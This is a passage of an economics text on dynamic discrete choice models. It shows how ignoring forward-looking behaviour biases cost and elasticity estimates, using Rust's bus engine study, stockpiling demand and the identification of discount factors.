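Many people share the colleague's attitude. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, asked people about a gamble with equal chances of winning $2,000 and losing $500. Roughly four in ten were willing to play it once, and six in ten to play it five times.

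Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, kept the number of gambles fixed and varied how many students decided on at once. In each of nine rounds, students received 200 cents and could bet any part of it. They had a two-in-three chance of losing the stake and otherwise won 2.5 times the stake. Students who bet one round at a time staked about half their money, while those who set their bets for three rounds at once staked about two-thirds. Someone who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains would similarly refuse a single round but accept a block of three.

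A far-sighted agent with ψ below RRA wouldn't show such a gap, because both groups faced nine rounds. The students who bet round by round seem to have given little weight to later rounds, although they knew about them. But the other group also saw results less often and couldn't adjust its bets within a block, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Varying how often the menu returns

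An analyst can test for foresight by keeping today's payoffs fixed and varying the announced time until the menu returns. The table shows the sure amount at which each of four agents stops choosing the coin flip. The far-sighted agents have δ = 0.9 and consume nothing between offers.

| Agent | Once only | Every 30 days | Every 7 days | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, RRA = 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
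| Far-sighted, standard utility, RRA = ψ = 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Far-sighted, Epstein–Zin, RRA = 0.5, ψ = 0 | $2.50 | $3.01 | $4.23 | $4.87 |
| Far-sighted, Epstein–Zin, RRA = 0, ψ = 0.5 | $5.00 | $4.88 | $3.74 | $2.74 |

If the switching point changes with the interval, the agent is looking ahead, and the direction of the change shows whether ψ is above or below RRA. The analyst should vary the sure amount as well as the interval because, as in the replacement test, the effect may not change the agent's choice when the offer is far from the switching point.

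If the agent can save, a change can also come from wealth. Frequent offers make the agent richer, and many people take more risks as they become richer, even with standard utility. They would resemble the agent with ψ below RRA. The analyst can avoid this problem by using rewards that the agent must consume immediately, such as juice.

Mistaken timing also looks like impatience here. For the agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5, the switching point when the menu returns every n days is

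$$2.5\,\big(1+\delta^{\,n/2}\big)$$

An agent that has a δ of 0.9 but believes every interval is seven times its real length will switch at the same amounts as one that judges time correctly and has a δ of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The two agree at every interval, so announcing more intervals won't distinguish them.

An agent may be looking ahead even if its switching point stays the same. With an outside income of $50 a day, the agent with ψ = 0 and RRA = 0.5 switches at about $4.99 whether the offer comes once or every day. An analyst who didn't know about the income would mistake it for a static agent that is nearly risk-neutral.

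The test can never distinguish a static agent from a far-sighted one with standard utility, because the static agent has no continuation value and the far-sighted agent's cancels. An analyst who only wants to measure risk aversion can ignore the difference, because both agents reveal the same RRA. To tell them apart, the analyst has to let the choice affect what comes next, as in the earlier example where tails ends the offer for good. Only the far-sighted agent will then accept a smaller sure payment to give up the flip.

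## When the choice changes the future

Outside the laboratory, choices usually affect what comes next. Someone who spends their savings, quits a job or wears out a machine has different options afterwards. A static analyst misjudges even an agent with standard utility in these cases, as in the example where tails ends the daily offer.

### Harold Zuercher's engines

Harold Zuercher (Rust spells it Zurcher) was the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided, for every bus, whether to replace the engine with a rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of Zuercher's records, with monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for 162 buses. The engines he replaced had run for over 200,000 miles on average, but some had run for little more than 80,000 and others for nearly 390,000.

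Rust wanted to infer the costs behind these decisions. He knew that a replacement cost about $9,500 for the newer buses, but he didn't know how fast Zuercher thought running costs rose with mileage. Running costs include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down, which doesn't appear in account books.

In Rust's model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Each month, Zuercher either keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping it costs more as mileage rises, and the mileage then grows by the distance the bus travels that month. Replacing it costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero. Zuercher minimises the discounted sum of these costs, so he has standard utility and no risk aversion.

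Without shocks, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, which Zuercher didn't do. Rust objects to explaining the spread with random mistakes, because that would contradict the model's assumption that Zuercher chooses optimally. Rust's shocks instead represent things that Zuercher knew and the analyst doesn't. A driver may have reported that the bus was running smoothly, or every service bay may have been full. Every month, each action gets a new shock of the kind that produces the logit rule.

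The assumption that the shocks are fresh each month is a strong one, because an engine with a lingering fault would have bad shocks for months in a row. Rust tested it by checking whether last month's decision helps to predict this month's once the mileage is known. It did for 67 newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for 37 older ones (p = 0.15). He suspected that the newer buses differed from one another in ways the model ignored.

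### Solving the agent's problem inside the search

Rust could estimate how mileage grows simply by counting how many mileage bins each bus moved up each month. Newer buses stayed in the same bin in 30% of months, moved up one bin in 69% and moved up two in 1%.

The costs are harder, because the chance that Zuercher replaces an engine today depends on what he expects from the engine later, which depends in turn on what he will do later. Rust's solution was to run one calculation inside another:

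1. Pick trial values for the replacement cost and for the rate at which running costs rise.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for an agent with those costs, which gives the value of every mileage bin.
3. Use these values to calculate the probability of replacement in each bin, and from that the probability of the whole record of decisions.
4. Change the trial values and repeat until the record is as probable as possible.

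Step 2 always has exactly one solution if δ is below 1. An analyst can find it by starting with any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side of the equation and repeating with the result, because each round multiplies the largest error by δ or less. Economists call such a solution a fixed point, so Rust named his method the nested fixed point algorithm. He used a faster way of finding the fixed point, but each trial still took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

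Decisions alone reveal costs only in units of the shocks, as with the logit rule earlier. Rust knew the price of a replacement in dollars, so he could convert the other costs to dollars too.

### The term that a static analyst omits

Suppose the agent is in state x. Write u_k(x) for the current utility of action k, Q_k(x′|x) for the probability that this action leads to state x′, and V(x′) for the value the agent expects in x′ before it learns the shocks there. For action k and some reference action K, the earlier formula for the log odds becomes

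$$\log\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(K\mid x)}=u_k(x)-u_K(x)+\delta\sum_{x'}\big[Q_k(x'\mid x)-Q_K(x'\mid x)\big]V(x')$$

An analyst using a static model mistakes the left-hand side for u_k − u_K, and the sum on the right is the resulting error. Rust describes the discounted continuation value as a "shadow price" for an action's consequences, and the analyst has to add this value to current utility to describe the agent's behaviour correctly.

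The error vanishes if δ is zero, because the agent then doesn't care about the future. It also vanishes if both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, as in a repeated menu. The error vanishes too if the actions lead to different states that the agent values equally, as they would if old engines cost the same to run as new ones.

Otherwise, the sign of the error depends on when an action's costs and benefits arrive. If the costs come first, as they do with an engine replacement, the static analyst will underestimate them. If the benefits come first, the static analyst will underestimate how much the agent enjoys the action.

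### A two-state engine

Suppose an engine is either new or old. Keeping it costs nothing this month if it is new and 1 if it is old, and in both cases the agent has an old engine next month. Replacing it costs 3 and gives the agent a new engine next month. The discount factor is 0.9, and the logit shocks average zero. The value of each state is then the logarithm of a sum over the two actions:

$$V(\text{new})=\ln\!\big(e^{0.9V(\text{old})}+e^{-3+0.9V(\text{new})}\big)$$
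$$V(\text{old})=\ln\!\big(e^{-1+0.9V(\text{old})}+e^{-3+0.9V(\text{new})}\big)$$

The solution is V(new) ≈ −6.61 and V(old) ≈ −7.45, so starting a month with a new engine is worth about 0.85 more than starting it with an old one, or 0.76 after discounting. The log odds of replacement are therefore −3 + 0.76 = −2.24 for a new engine and −3 + 1 + 0.76 = −1.24 for an old one. The agent replaces new engines in about 9.6% of months and old ones in about 22.5%.

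A static analyst who sees these rates infers a replacement cost of 2.24 instead of 3. To this analyst, an agent that replaces engines so often must find it cheap. The size of the error depends on how patient the agent is:

| Discount factor | Replacement rate, new engine | Replacement rate, old engine | Replacement cost that a static analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 17.4% | 2.56 |
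| 0.9 | 9.6% | 22.5% | 2.24 |
| 0.99 | 10.2% | 23.7% | 2.17 |

The static analyst still estimates the running cost correctly, at exactly 1, because the example has only two states. An engine that is kept will be old next period whatever its condition now, so the omitted term is the same in both states, and the analyst mistakes all of it for a lower replacement cost.

With a third state, a static analyst also gets the running costs wrong. Suppose a new engine becomes worn after one month and old after two, with running costs of 0, 1 and 2, and everything else stays the same. The agent now replaces new engines in 12% of months, worn ones in 37% and old ones in 61%. The analyst infers a replacement cost of 1.99 and running costs of 1.46 for worn engines and 2.46 for old ones. An agent who keeps a worn engine will have an old one next month, which is worse than the worn one that follows from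 keeping a new engine. The analyst mistakes this future disadvantage for a cost the agent incurs today.

If an analyst only wants to predict behaviour, wrong costs that fit the observed frequencies perfectly may do no harm, depending on the prediction. In the two-state engine example, suppose the price of a replacement unexpectedly falls from 3 to 2 for one month. The price returns to 3 the next month, so the values of the two states don't change. The log odds of replacement rise by exactly 1, as the static analyst would predict.

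If the price falls permanently, a new engine loses some of its advantage, because the agent can replace an old one cheaply later. The gap between the two states shrinks from 0.85 to 0.70, and the log odds rise by only 0.87. In the long run, the agent replaces its engine in 34% of months, up from 20%, while the static analyst predicts 36%. If the price rises permanently to 4, the agent replaces its engine in 9.7% of months, while the static analyst predicts 9.1%. The static analyst overestimates the response to both changes.

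### From frequencies to values without solving the problem

Rust's algorithm has to solve the Bellman equation again for every trial set of costs. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided this by proving that, for a known distribution of shocks, each set of choice probabilities in a state corresponds to only one set of differences between the actions' total values. The analyst can therefore estimate these differences directly from the observed choice frequencies.

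With logit shocks, the value of being in a state equals the value of any action available there, excluding the shock, minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes that action. If the agent rarely takes an action, another option must usually be better, so the state is worth much more than that action alone.

In the two-state engine, replacing is worth the same whether the engine is new or old, since it costs 3 and leads to a new engine either way. That common value cancels when the analyst subtracts one state's value from the other's:

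$$V(\text{new})-V(\text{old})=\ln\frac{P(\text{replace}\mid\text{old})}{P(\text{replace}\mid\text{new})}=\ln\frac{0.225}{0.096}\approx 0.85$$

The analyst multiplies this by 0.9 and adds the result to the static estimate of 2.24, which gives the true replacement cost of 3. The analyst uses the ratio of two frequencies instead of solving the Bellman equation.

The analyst had to know that δ was 0.9. If the analyst had assumed a δ of 0.5, the same frequencies would have given a replacement cost of 2.66 and an equally good fit. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that economists have long known the model isn't identified without further assumptions. It also confirms that Hotz and Miller's step from frequencies to value differences still works when the agent is present-biased.

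Hotz and Miller needed the shortcut because they were studying contraception, where a couple's state includes its history of births, and there were too many possible histories to solve the full problem repeatedly. They illustrate the method with a couple that decides in each period whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is permanent, so its value is the discounted utility of the children the couple already has. The value of waiting then depends only on the value of sterilisation in the next period and the probability that the couple will choose it then, so the analyst doesn't have to look any further ahead.

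The shortcut depends on good estimates of how often the agent makes each choice in every state, which a small record may not provide. Few of Rust's buses ran for more than 300,000 miles, so the raw replacement rate in the mileage bins above that jumps to 0 or 1 depending on what happened to a single bus. The analyst also still has to solve the agent's problem to predict behaviour under new conditions. Hotz and Miller say the only exception is when the record already contains other agents who behave as this one would under those conditions.

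### How wrong was the static reading of Zuercher?

Rust estimated his model twice, once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and once with a discount factor of 0, which turns the analyst into a static one. For the newer buses, he obtained these figures, in units of the shocks:

| | δ = 0.9999 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 11.73 | 8.30 |
| Monthly running cost added by each 5,000 miles | 0.0048 | 0.1099 |

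The errors go in the same directions as in the three-state engine, but the error in running costs is far larger. A bus engine lasts for years, so replacing it lowers costs for many months, and a static analyst has to attribute all of those savings to the present month.

In dollars, the forward-looking estimates imply that monthly running costs rise by a little under $4 for every 5,000 miles, while the static estimates imply about $126. An engine with 300,000 miles would therefore cost only about $230 a month more to run than a new one by the forward-looking estimates, but roughly $7,500 more by the static ones, which is most of the price of a replacement. Rust considers the static figure implausible and takes it as a reason to believe that Zuercher's discount factor was high.

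The forward-looking model also explains why Zuercher replaced the engines of one group of newer buses about 58,000 miles sooner than those of the older ones, even though each replacement on the newer buses cost about 25% more. According to Rust's estimates, Zuercher thought that running costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses.

The statistical case against the static model is weaker than these dollar figures suggest. Rust rejects the model for the newer buses (p = 0.029) but narrowly fails to reject it at the 5% level for the older ones (p = 0.053). He also rejects it when he pools all 104 buses (p below 0.001), but he finds overwhelming evidence that the two groups have different costs and shouldn't be pooled. These p-values also assume that running costs rise linearly with mileage. With a cubic curve, the static model fits almost as well as the forward-looking one.

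The results don't depend on a programming error that Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found in Rust's data. The original code rounded mileage up instead of down, which put some buses in the wrong bin in the month after a replacement. Ferrall corrected the error, re-estimated everything and got almost the same p-values (0.029, 0.052 and 0.0003).

Rust also showed Zuercher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which best described his own behaviour. Zuercher chose curves that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, as they do in Rust's preferred forward-looking models. In the static model for the older buses, the probability keeps climbing and passes 20% by 450,000 miles. Zuercher explained that running costs rise very slowly with mileage. Mechanics replace individual parts as they fail, so even a very old engine contains many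 new parts.

The two models also make different predictions for cheaper or more expensive engines. At the price Zuercher paid for parts, they predict the same number of replacements, because Rust fitted both to the same record. Away from that price, the static model predicts a much stronger response, with too many replacements when engines are cheap and too few when they are expensive. Prices had hardly changed during the ten years, so Rust couldn't check either prediction against data.

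### Sales and stockpiles

Shops often change their prices, so analysts of consumer demand can observe many responses. The difficulty is that most of the changes are temporary. A household that buys extra detergent during a sale has some left over at the start of the next month, so its choice has changed the state in which it makes later choices.

Suppose 100 households each use one bottle of detergent a month. The price is $10, except every fourth month, when it is $8. Sixty households buy one bottle every month. The other forty buy four bottles at each sale and none in between. The shop sells 60 bottles in an ordinary month and 220 in a sale month, so an analyst using a static model concludes that a 20% price cut nearly quadruples demand. But if the price stayed at $8 permanently, no household would have a reason to stockpile, and the shop would sell 100 bottles a month, the same as its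 present average.

Real households also use more when prices are low and switch between brands, so the error is smaller in practice. Hendel and Nevo (2006), in *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior*, estimated a dynamic model of household purchases from two years of scanner data. They found that static estimates overstate own-price elasticities by 30%. (A product's own-price elasticity is the percentage change in its sales when its price rises by 1%.) A firm or regulator that relied on the static figures would overestimate how much a lasting price rise would reduce a product's sales.

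Ignoring the past can cause the opposite error. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) compares static and dynamic estimates for six product categories with ten products each. Its dynamic model allows for inertia, meaning that a household's last purchase affects its current one. The average own-price elasticities are clearly negative for every product in the dynamic model, but the static estimates are weaker and too uncertain to rule out no response to price. According to the paper, a static analyst mistakes a habit for a fixed taste, and so underestimates how much price matters to a household not bound by the habit.

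The result differs from Hendel and Nevo's because inertia doesn't require the household to look ahead. Stockpiling makes demand look more responsive than it is and habit makes it look less responsive, so an analyst can't correct static elasticities by always shrinking them. The same household may both stockpile and buy out of habit.

Better data on prices won't remove either error. The standard methods for estimating demand usually address the problem that firms charge more for products with qualities that shoppers can see and the analyst can't. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) points out that these methods don't reveal how consumption today changes preferences tomorrow. It proposes a measure of how far the data depart from what stable, well-behaved preferences would allow. The analyst can use a static model as an approximation if the departure is small, but if it is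 large, the analyst shouldn't treat what people pay for a product's features as a measure of how much those features benefit them.

### Dropping separability as well

Lu and colleagues keep the continuation value in Rust's model but replace the simple sum with a version of Epstein–Zin preferences. The value of an action that gives consumption c today and leads to state x′ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\Big((1-\delta)\,u(c)+\delta\,\varphi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

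The outer expectation is over this month's mileage, which Zuercher doesn't know when he decides. The parameter ρ in u sets how strongly he prefers smooth income. The parameter α sets his attitude to risk, and together α and ρ determine the curvature of φ. Here ρ and α correspond to the earlier ψ and RRA, but they apply to gains and losses in dollars instead of percentages, because the earlier power functions can't handle months when the bus loses money. If α = ρ, φ is a straight line and he has standard utility.

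Lu and colleagues also let the bus earn revenue in proportion to the miles it travels, so a month of heavy use brings in more money now but raises running costs later. They argue that replacing the engine resolves some of the uncertainty about engine failure early, at a known cost, while keeping the engine leaves it unresolved for longer.

The curved function φ makes estimation much harder. In Rust's model, the shock is added to an action's value, which produces the logit formula. Here the shock is part of consumption and enters both u and φ. The logit formula no longer applies, and neither does Hotz and Miller's proof that the analyst can recover values from choice frequencies. Lu and colleagues therefore simulate the shocks. They guess the value of every mileage bin and draw 2,500 pairs of shocks, each with one shock for keeping and one for replacing. For each pair, they calculate which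 action is better and what it is worth, and the average of these values over all pairs becomes the new guess. They repeat this until the values stop changing. The share of pairs for which replacing is better then gives the probability of replacement, and an outer search adjusts the parameters to fit the record, as in Rust's algorithm.

A δ below 1 no longer guarantees that the Bellman equation has only one solution. Lu and colleagues prove that at least one exists under mild conditions, and that the procedure converges to the highest solution if it starts from the highest possible values and to the lowest if it starts from the lowest. If both runs reach the same solution, it is the only one. They found only one solution in every simulation and estimate they report.

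They fitted several versions of the model to the engine data. The table shows three of them, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Non-separable | Separable (α = ρ) | Rust's original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk parameter α | 0.102 (0.509) | 0.146 (0.010) | – |
| Smoothing parameter ρ | 0.556 (0.020) | same as α | – |
| Running cost per unit of mileage | 0.108 (0.012) | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.021 (0.001) |
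| Revenue per unit of mileage | 0.053 (0.007) | 0.102 (0.083) | – |
| Log-likelihood | −299.44 | −300.81 | −301.63 |

Dropping the assumption of separability more than triples the estimate of running costs. The higher estimate is more accurate only if Zuercher's preferences are non-separable, and there is little evidence that they are.

Lu and colleagues reject separability only at the 10% level (p = 0.097). The standard error of α is 0.51, about five times the estimate, so α lies less than one standard error below ρ. An α below ρ would mean that Zuercher preferred uncertainty to end late, but the large standard error leaves a lot of doubt about whether he did. It also leaves doubt about their claim that the separable model overestimates his aversion to risk, since that model's estimate of 0.146 is well within the margin of error around 0.102.

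The non-separable model has three more parameters than Rust's original model and improves the log-likelihood by only 2.2. A standard joint test of the three parameters gives a p-value of about 0.22. That p-value is too high, because α and ρ can't be negative and the original model sets both to zero, but the support for the non-separable model is still not strong. There is better evidence that Zuercher looked ahead, at least if running costs rise linearly. When Rust pooled the same buses, moving from δ = 0 to δ = 0.9999 improved the log-likelihood by 6.4 without adding any parameters.

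Lu and colleagues also fix δ at 0.9 instead of estimating it. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a dollar received in a year is worth 28 cents today, so the Zuercher in their model is far less patient than the one in Rust's. They don't report whether separability would still fail at a δ near 1. It could well hold there, because the discount factor and the shape of the preferences both affect how much a future breakdown matters today.

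To show how the choice of model could affect policy, Lu and colleagues imagine a programme that pays Zuercher a fixed sum each month in place of revenue that varies with mileage. They calculate that the payment that would leave him as well off as before is $120 under one model and $61.60 under the other. The paper's introduction gives $120 for the non-separable model and $61.60 for the separable one, but its results section gives the reverse.

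The results section is probably right. The fixed payment replaces the revenue, and the non-separable model's estimate of revenue per mile is 52% of the separable model's. The ratio of $61.60 to $120 is almost the same, at 51%. But this undermines Lu and colleagues' explanation for the gap, which is that an agent who prefers late resolution minds uncertain revenue less and so accepts a smaller payment. Nearly all of the gap seems to come from the difference between the two revenue estimates, and the one behind the $120 has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself.

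## Recovering the discount factor from field data

Rust chose his discount factors in advance, and so did Lu and colleagues. Economists usually do this because they can't infer the discount factor from a record of choices and states without further assumptions. Rust proved this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed the extent of the problem in 2002.

### Every discount factor fits

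For any discount factor δ below 1, some set of utilities makes the model reproduce the observed choices exactly. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to construct these utilities. The analyst picks δ and sets the current utility of one action, the reference action, to zero in every state. The choice frequencies and the probabilities of moving between states then give the reference action's total value in each state. The log odds of choosing another action over the reference action give the difference between their total values. Each action's current utility is its total value minus the discounted value of the states it leads to.

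Each step has exactly one solution, so each δ gives its own set of utilities, and all these sets fit the data equally well. With J states and K actions, the data contain J(K − 1) log odds. The analyst needs all of them to determine the J(K − 1) unknown utilities, so none are left to determine δ.

In the two-state engine example, the agent replaces new engines in 9.6% of months and old ones in 22.5%. The ratio of these rates puts the difference in value between a new and an old engine at 0.847, whatever δ is. The log odds of replacing a new engine are −2.24, which must equal 0.847δ minus the replacement cost. Therefore

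$$\text{replacement cost}=2.24+0.847\,\delta$$

An agent with a δ of 0 and a replacement cost of 2.24 behaves exactly like one with a δ of 0.99 and a replacement cost of 3.08. More months of data would make the estimates of the two replacement rates more precise, but would never distinguish these agents.

The company's accounts could determine δ if they gave the ratio of the replacement cost to the extra monthly cost of running an old engine. A replacement price in dollars isn't enough by itself, because the model measures costs in units of the shocks. But the extra running cost is 1 in those units for every δ, so if a replacement costs three times as much, the replacement cost must be 3 and δ must be 0.9. The accounts have to be accurate, because a replacement cost of 2.85, which is 5% lower, would give a δ of 0.72. Rust couldn't do this calculation, because his running costs included lost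 goodwill. His case against a δ of 0 relied on the assumption that these costs rise linearly.

### What an extra menu would add

Lu and Saito's theorem is consistent with this result because their analyst sees choices from every repeated menu. In their framework, an option can combine any consumption today with any menu tomorrow, and $3 today has the same current utility whichever menu follows. The analyst can therefore vary tomorrow's menu without changing today's utility. Field data usually come from a single decision problem, in which the same action in the same state always has the same consequences.

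Suppose the analyst could, just once, offer the owner of a new engine a replacement that will be old by next month, like the current one. The continuation value would cancel, and the log odds of replacement would fall from −2.24 to −3, so the owner would accept 4.7% of the time instead of 9.6%. The analyst would learn that the replacement cost is 3 and that the usual prospect of a new engine next month adds 0.76 to the log odds. Dividing 0.76 by 0.847 gives a δ of 0.9.

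Because no company would sell such an engine, analysts of field data look for circumstances that happen to change an agent's future without changing its present.

### Variables that change only the future

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable changes the agent's future prospects but not its current utility. Abbring and Daljord take one example from research on US Medicare drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same today whether they have spent $1,000 or $2,400 so far, but at $2,400 it is more likely to take them past the point where they pay full price. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while a patient who looked ahead would start earlier.

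An engine example shows how such a restriction gives a value for δ. Suppose an engine is new for one month, worn for the next and old from then on. New and worn engines cost the same to run, an old one costs 1 more, and a replacement costs 3. An agent with a δ of 0 would replace new and worn engines equally often. An agent with a δ of 0.9 replaces the engine in 7.99% of the months when it is new, 14.83% when it is worn and 32.13% when it is old. The agent replaces worn engines more often than new ones because a worn engine that it keeps will be old next month.

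The log odds of replacement are 0.696 higher for a worn engine than for a new one. Both cost the same to run, so the whole difference must come from future value, and it equals δ times the difference in value between a worn engine and an old one. By Hotz and Miller's shortcut, that difference in value is the logarithm of 32.13/14.83, or 0.773. The analyst can therefore calculate δ as 0.696/0.773, or 0.90, without knowing any of the costs.

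The general version uses the same two steps. Let K be the reference action, with its current utility set to zero, and let m(x) = −log P(K|x). This is how much the agent gains, on average, from being free to choose in state x instead of having to take action K. The value of a state is then

$$V(x)=m(x)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}_K[m(x_1)]+\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}_K[m(x_2)]+\cdots$$

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that the agent would reach by taking action K in every period. The analyst can observe everything in this formula except δ.

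Now suppose that another action, k, has the same current utility in two states, a and b. Write L(x) for the log odds of choosing k over K in state x, and D(x) for how much higher the expected value of next period's state is after k than after K. Subtracting the log-odds formula for state b from the one for state a removes the utilities:

$$L(a)-L(b)=\delta\,\big[D(a)-D(b)\big]$$

Abbring and Daljord call this a moment condition. Its left side is computed directly from the choice frequencies, and its right side depends only on δ and observed probabilities.

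### Why there can be several answers

The equation can have more than one solution for δ. D also depends on δ, so the right side needn't rise steadily as δ rises. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which the left side is 0.04 and the discount factors 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation.

In that example, choosing k improves the agent's prospects for the next period more in state a than in state b, but makes its later prospects slightly worse. An agent with a δ of 0.34 hardly counts the later losses, so the bracket is about 0.12, but it gives that difference little weight. For an agent with a δ of 0.95, the later losses count and reduce the bracket to about 0.04, but the agent gives the difference much more weight. Both agents therefore respond equally strongly to the change of state.

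*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that, apart from degenerate cases, there are at most as many solutions as states. A second exclusion restriction will often leave only one solution, but this may not help much with real data. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one condition has the solutions 0.17 and 0.90 and another has 0.07 and 0.90, so δ must be 0.90. When they add errors to the choice probabilities that are too small to change the second decimal place, the two conditions no longer share a solution, and the data are about equally consistent with any δ from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91.

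An engine replacement avoids the problem because the old engine's condition no longer matters afterward. Every term after m(x) in the formula for V is then the same in every state and cancels, so the bracket is a fixed number and only one δ solves the equation. The same is true when the reference action ends the problem, as when a firm leaves a market. In Rust's data, however, the analyst would need two mileages at which an engine costs the same to run, which Abbring and Daljord consider a questionable assumption.

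A known last period also helps. The agent has no future to consider then, so its choices reveal its current utilities directly. If those utilities were the same one period earlier, any change in behaviour between the two periods must come from the agent considering the future, and again at most one discount factor fits the data.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction, which gives at most one solution for δ. They compare two plans. The agent takes action k now in one plan and action K now in the other. In both, it takes K next period and chooses freely after that. They call the difference in value between these plans the current value of k and assume it is the same in two states. The equation is then linear in δ. Its solution is 0.31 in the example where the other restriction gives both 0.34 and 0.95.

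Despite its name, the current value includes future utilities and depends on δ. An analyst can argue that a prescription costs a patient the same today at two spending levels, but it is hard to see why two such artificial plans should differ by the same amount in both states. Abbring and Daljord note that applied researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it covered variables that leave current utility unchanged. The two assumptions are equivalent when the reference action resets or ends the problem, but can otherwise give different answers.

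Either assumption also makes the model testable, because the equation may then have no solution with δ between 0 and 1. Without either assumption, the model can fit any choices.

### Solar panels in Flanders

Between 2006 and 2012, Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, subsidised household solar panels mainly by promising payments for the electricity they would later produce. Households that installed panels at the start received €450 per megawatt-hour, guaranteed for 20 years. By the end of 2012, new adopters received €90 for 10 years. The government announced the cuts in advance and applied them only to new installations, so the cuts changed the future benefits of buying panels but not the upfront price.

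*Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption* (De Groote and Verboven, 2018) uses these changes to estimate a discount factor. In the model, a household decides each month whether to buy or wait, and makes no further decisions once it buys. The discount factor affects both how much the household values the future payments and how willing it is to wait for cheaper panels. If households respond as strongly to the loss of €1 in future benefits as to a price increase of 50 cents, they must value those benefits at half their market value.

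That is roughly what De Groote and Verboven found. Households discounted future benefits at a real interest rate of 15% a year, when the market rate was about 3%. This corresponds to a yearly δ of about 0.87 instead of 0.97. At 3%, a payment of €1,000 a year for 20 years is worth about €14,900 today, but at 15% only about €6,300.

De Groote and Verboven point out that the 15% could reflect short-sightedness or doubts that the government would keep paying. Households that couldn't borrow at the market rate would also discount the payments this heavily. The exclusion restriction identifies how much weight households gave to the promised payments, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

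They calculate that upfront subsidies would have achieved the same result for €1.9 billion less, a saving of 51%. An analyst who assumed a discount rate of 3% would have expected little or no saving, because households discounting at that rate would have valued the promised payments at about what they cost.

### Assumptions about the shape of utility

Sometimes no variable changes only the future, but the analyst still knows something about the shape of current utility. In the engine example with three ages, suppose the analyst doesn't know that new and worn engines cost the same to run, and assumes only that an engine never gets cheaper to run as it ages. The choice frequencies imply that a worn engine costs 0.696 − 0.773δ more to run than a new one. Under this weaker assumption the difference can't be negative, so the analyst learns that δ is at most 0.90 but not its exact value.

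*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) works out what such assumptions imply in general. Some assumptions set two quantities equal, for example that a firm's profit doubles when all prices double. These lead to polynomial equations in the discount factor, which have only a few solutions. Assumptions that only rank quantities, such as monotonicity (profit never falls as market conditions improve) or concavity (each further improvement adds less), lead to inequalities, which usually leave a range of possible discount factors.

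Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Farmers there differ in how they rotate crops, so the model allows for several types, each with its own discount factor. Hao and colleagues assumed that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, which put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 for the type that plants corn after corn about 40% of the time. Most studies fix the discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99, above this whole range. Hao and colleagues cite several other studies that also estimated values below 0.9.

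### Present bias in field data

A present-biased agent has two discount parameters, β and δ, so the analyst needs at least two exclusion restrictions. The analyst also needs at least three periods of choices, because two periods reveal only the product βδ.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* shows that two restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ, provided the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it correctly predicts its own later choices. In practice, the estimates are poor. The paper simulates a million agents with a β of 0.80 and a δ of 0.50 over three periods, and repeats this 100 times. The estimates of β and δ vary widely, but their product stays close to the true 0.40. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting gets a δ of 0.40, which gives the right weight to payoffs in the next period but too little to later ones. This estimate would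 give a payoff three periods away a weight of 0.064, when the agent actually gives it 0.10.

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2022) recovers a single value for each parameter from the way choices change as a deadline gets closer. The agent must be sophisticated, with current utilities that stay the same over time. The analyst also needs at least 14 periods of data for a problem with five states. The precision is again low. In a simulation of 10,000 agents with a true β of 0.85 and a true δ of 0.9, the standard errors are 0.20 and 0.15 respectively, so the analyst couldn't distinguish these agents from agents with no present bias.

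Neither method can measure naivety. A naive agent's choices depend on what it wrongly expects to do later, and Tsubota notes that the analyst never observes those expectations.

All these methods also assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the random shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that, if the shocks could have almost any distribution, the data would be consistent with every discount factor between 0 and 1, even when the analyst knows the form of the utility function.

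### Putting a task off

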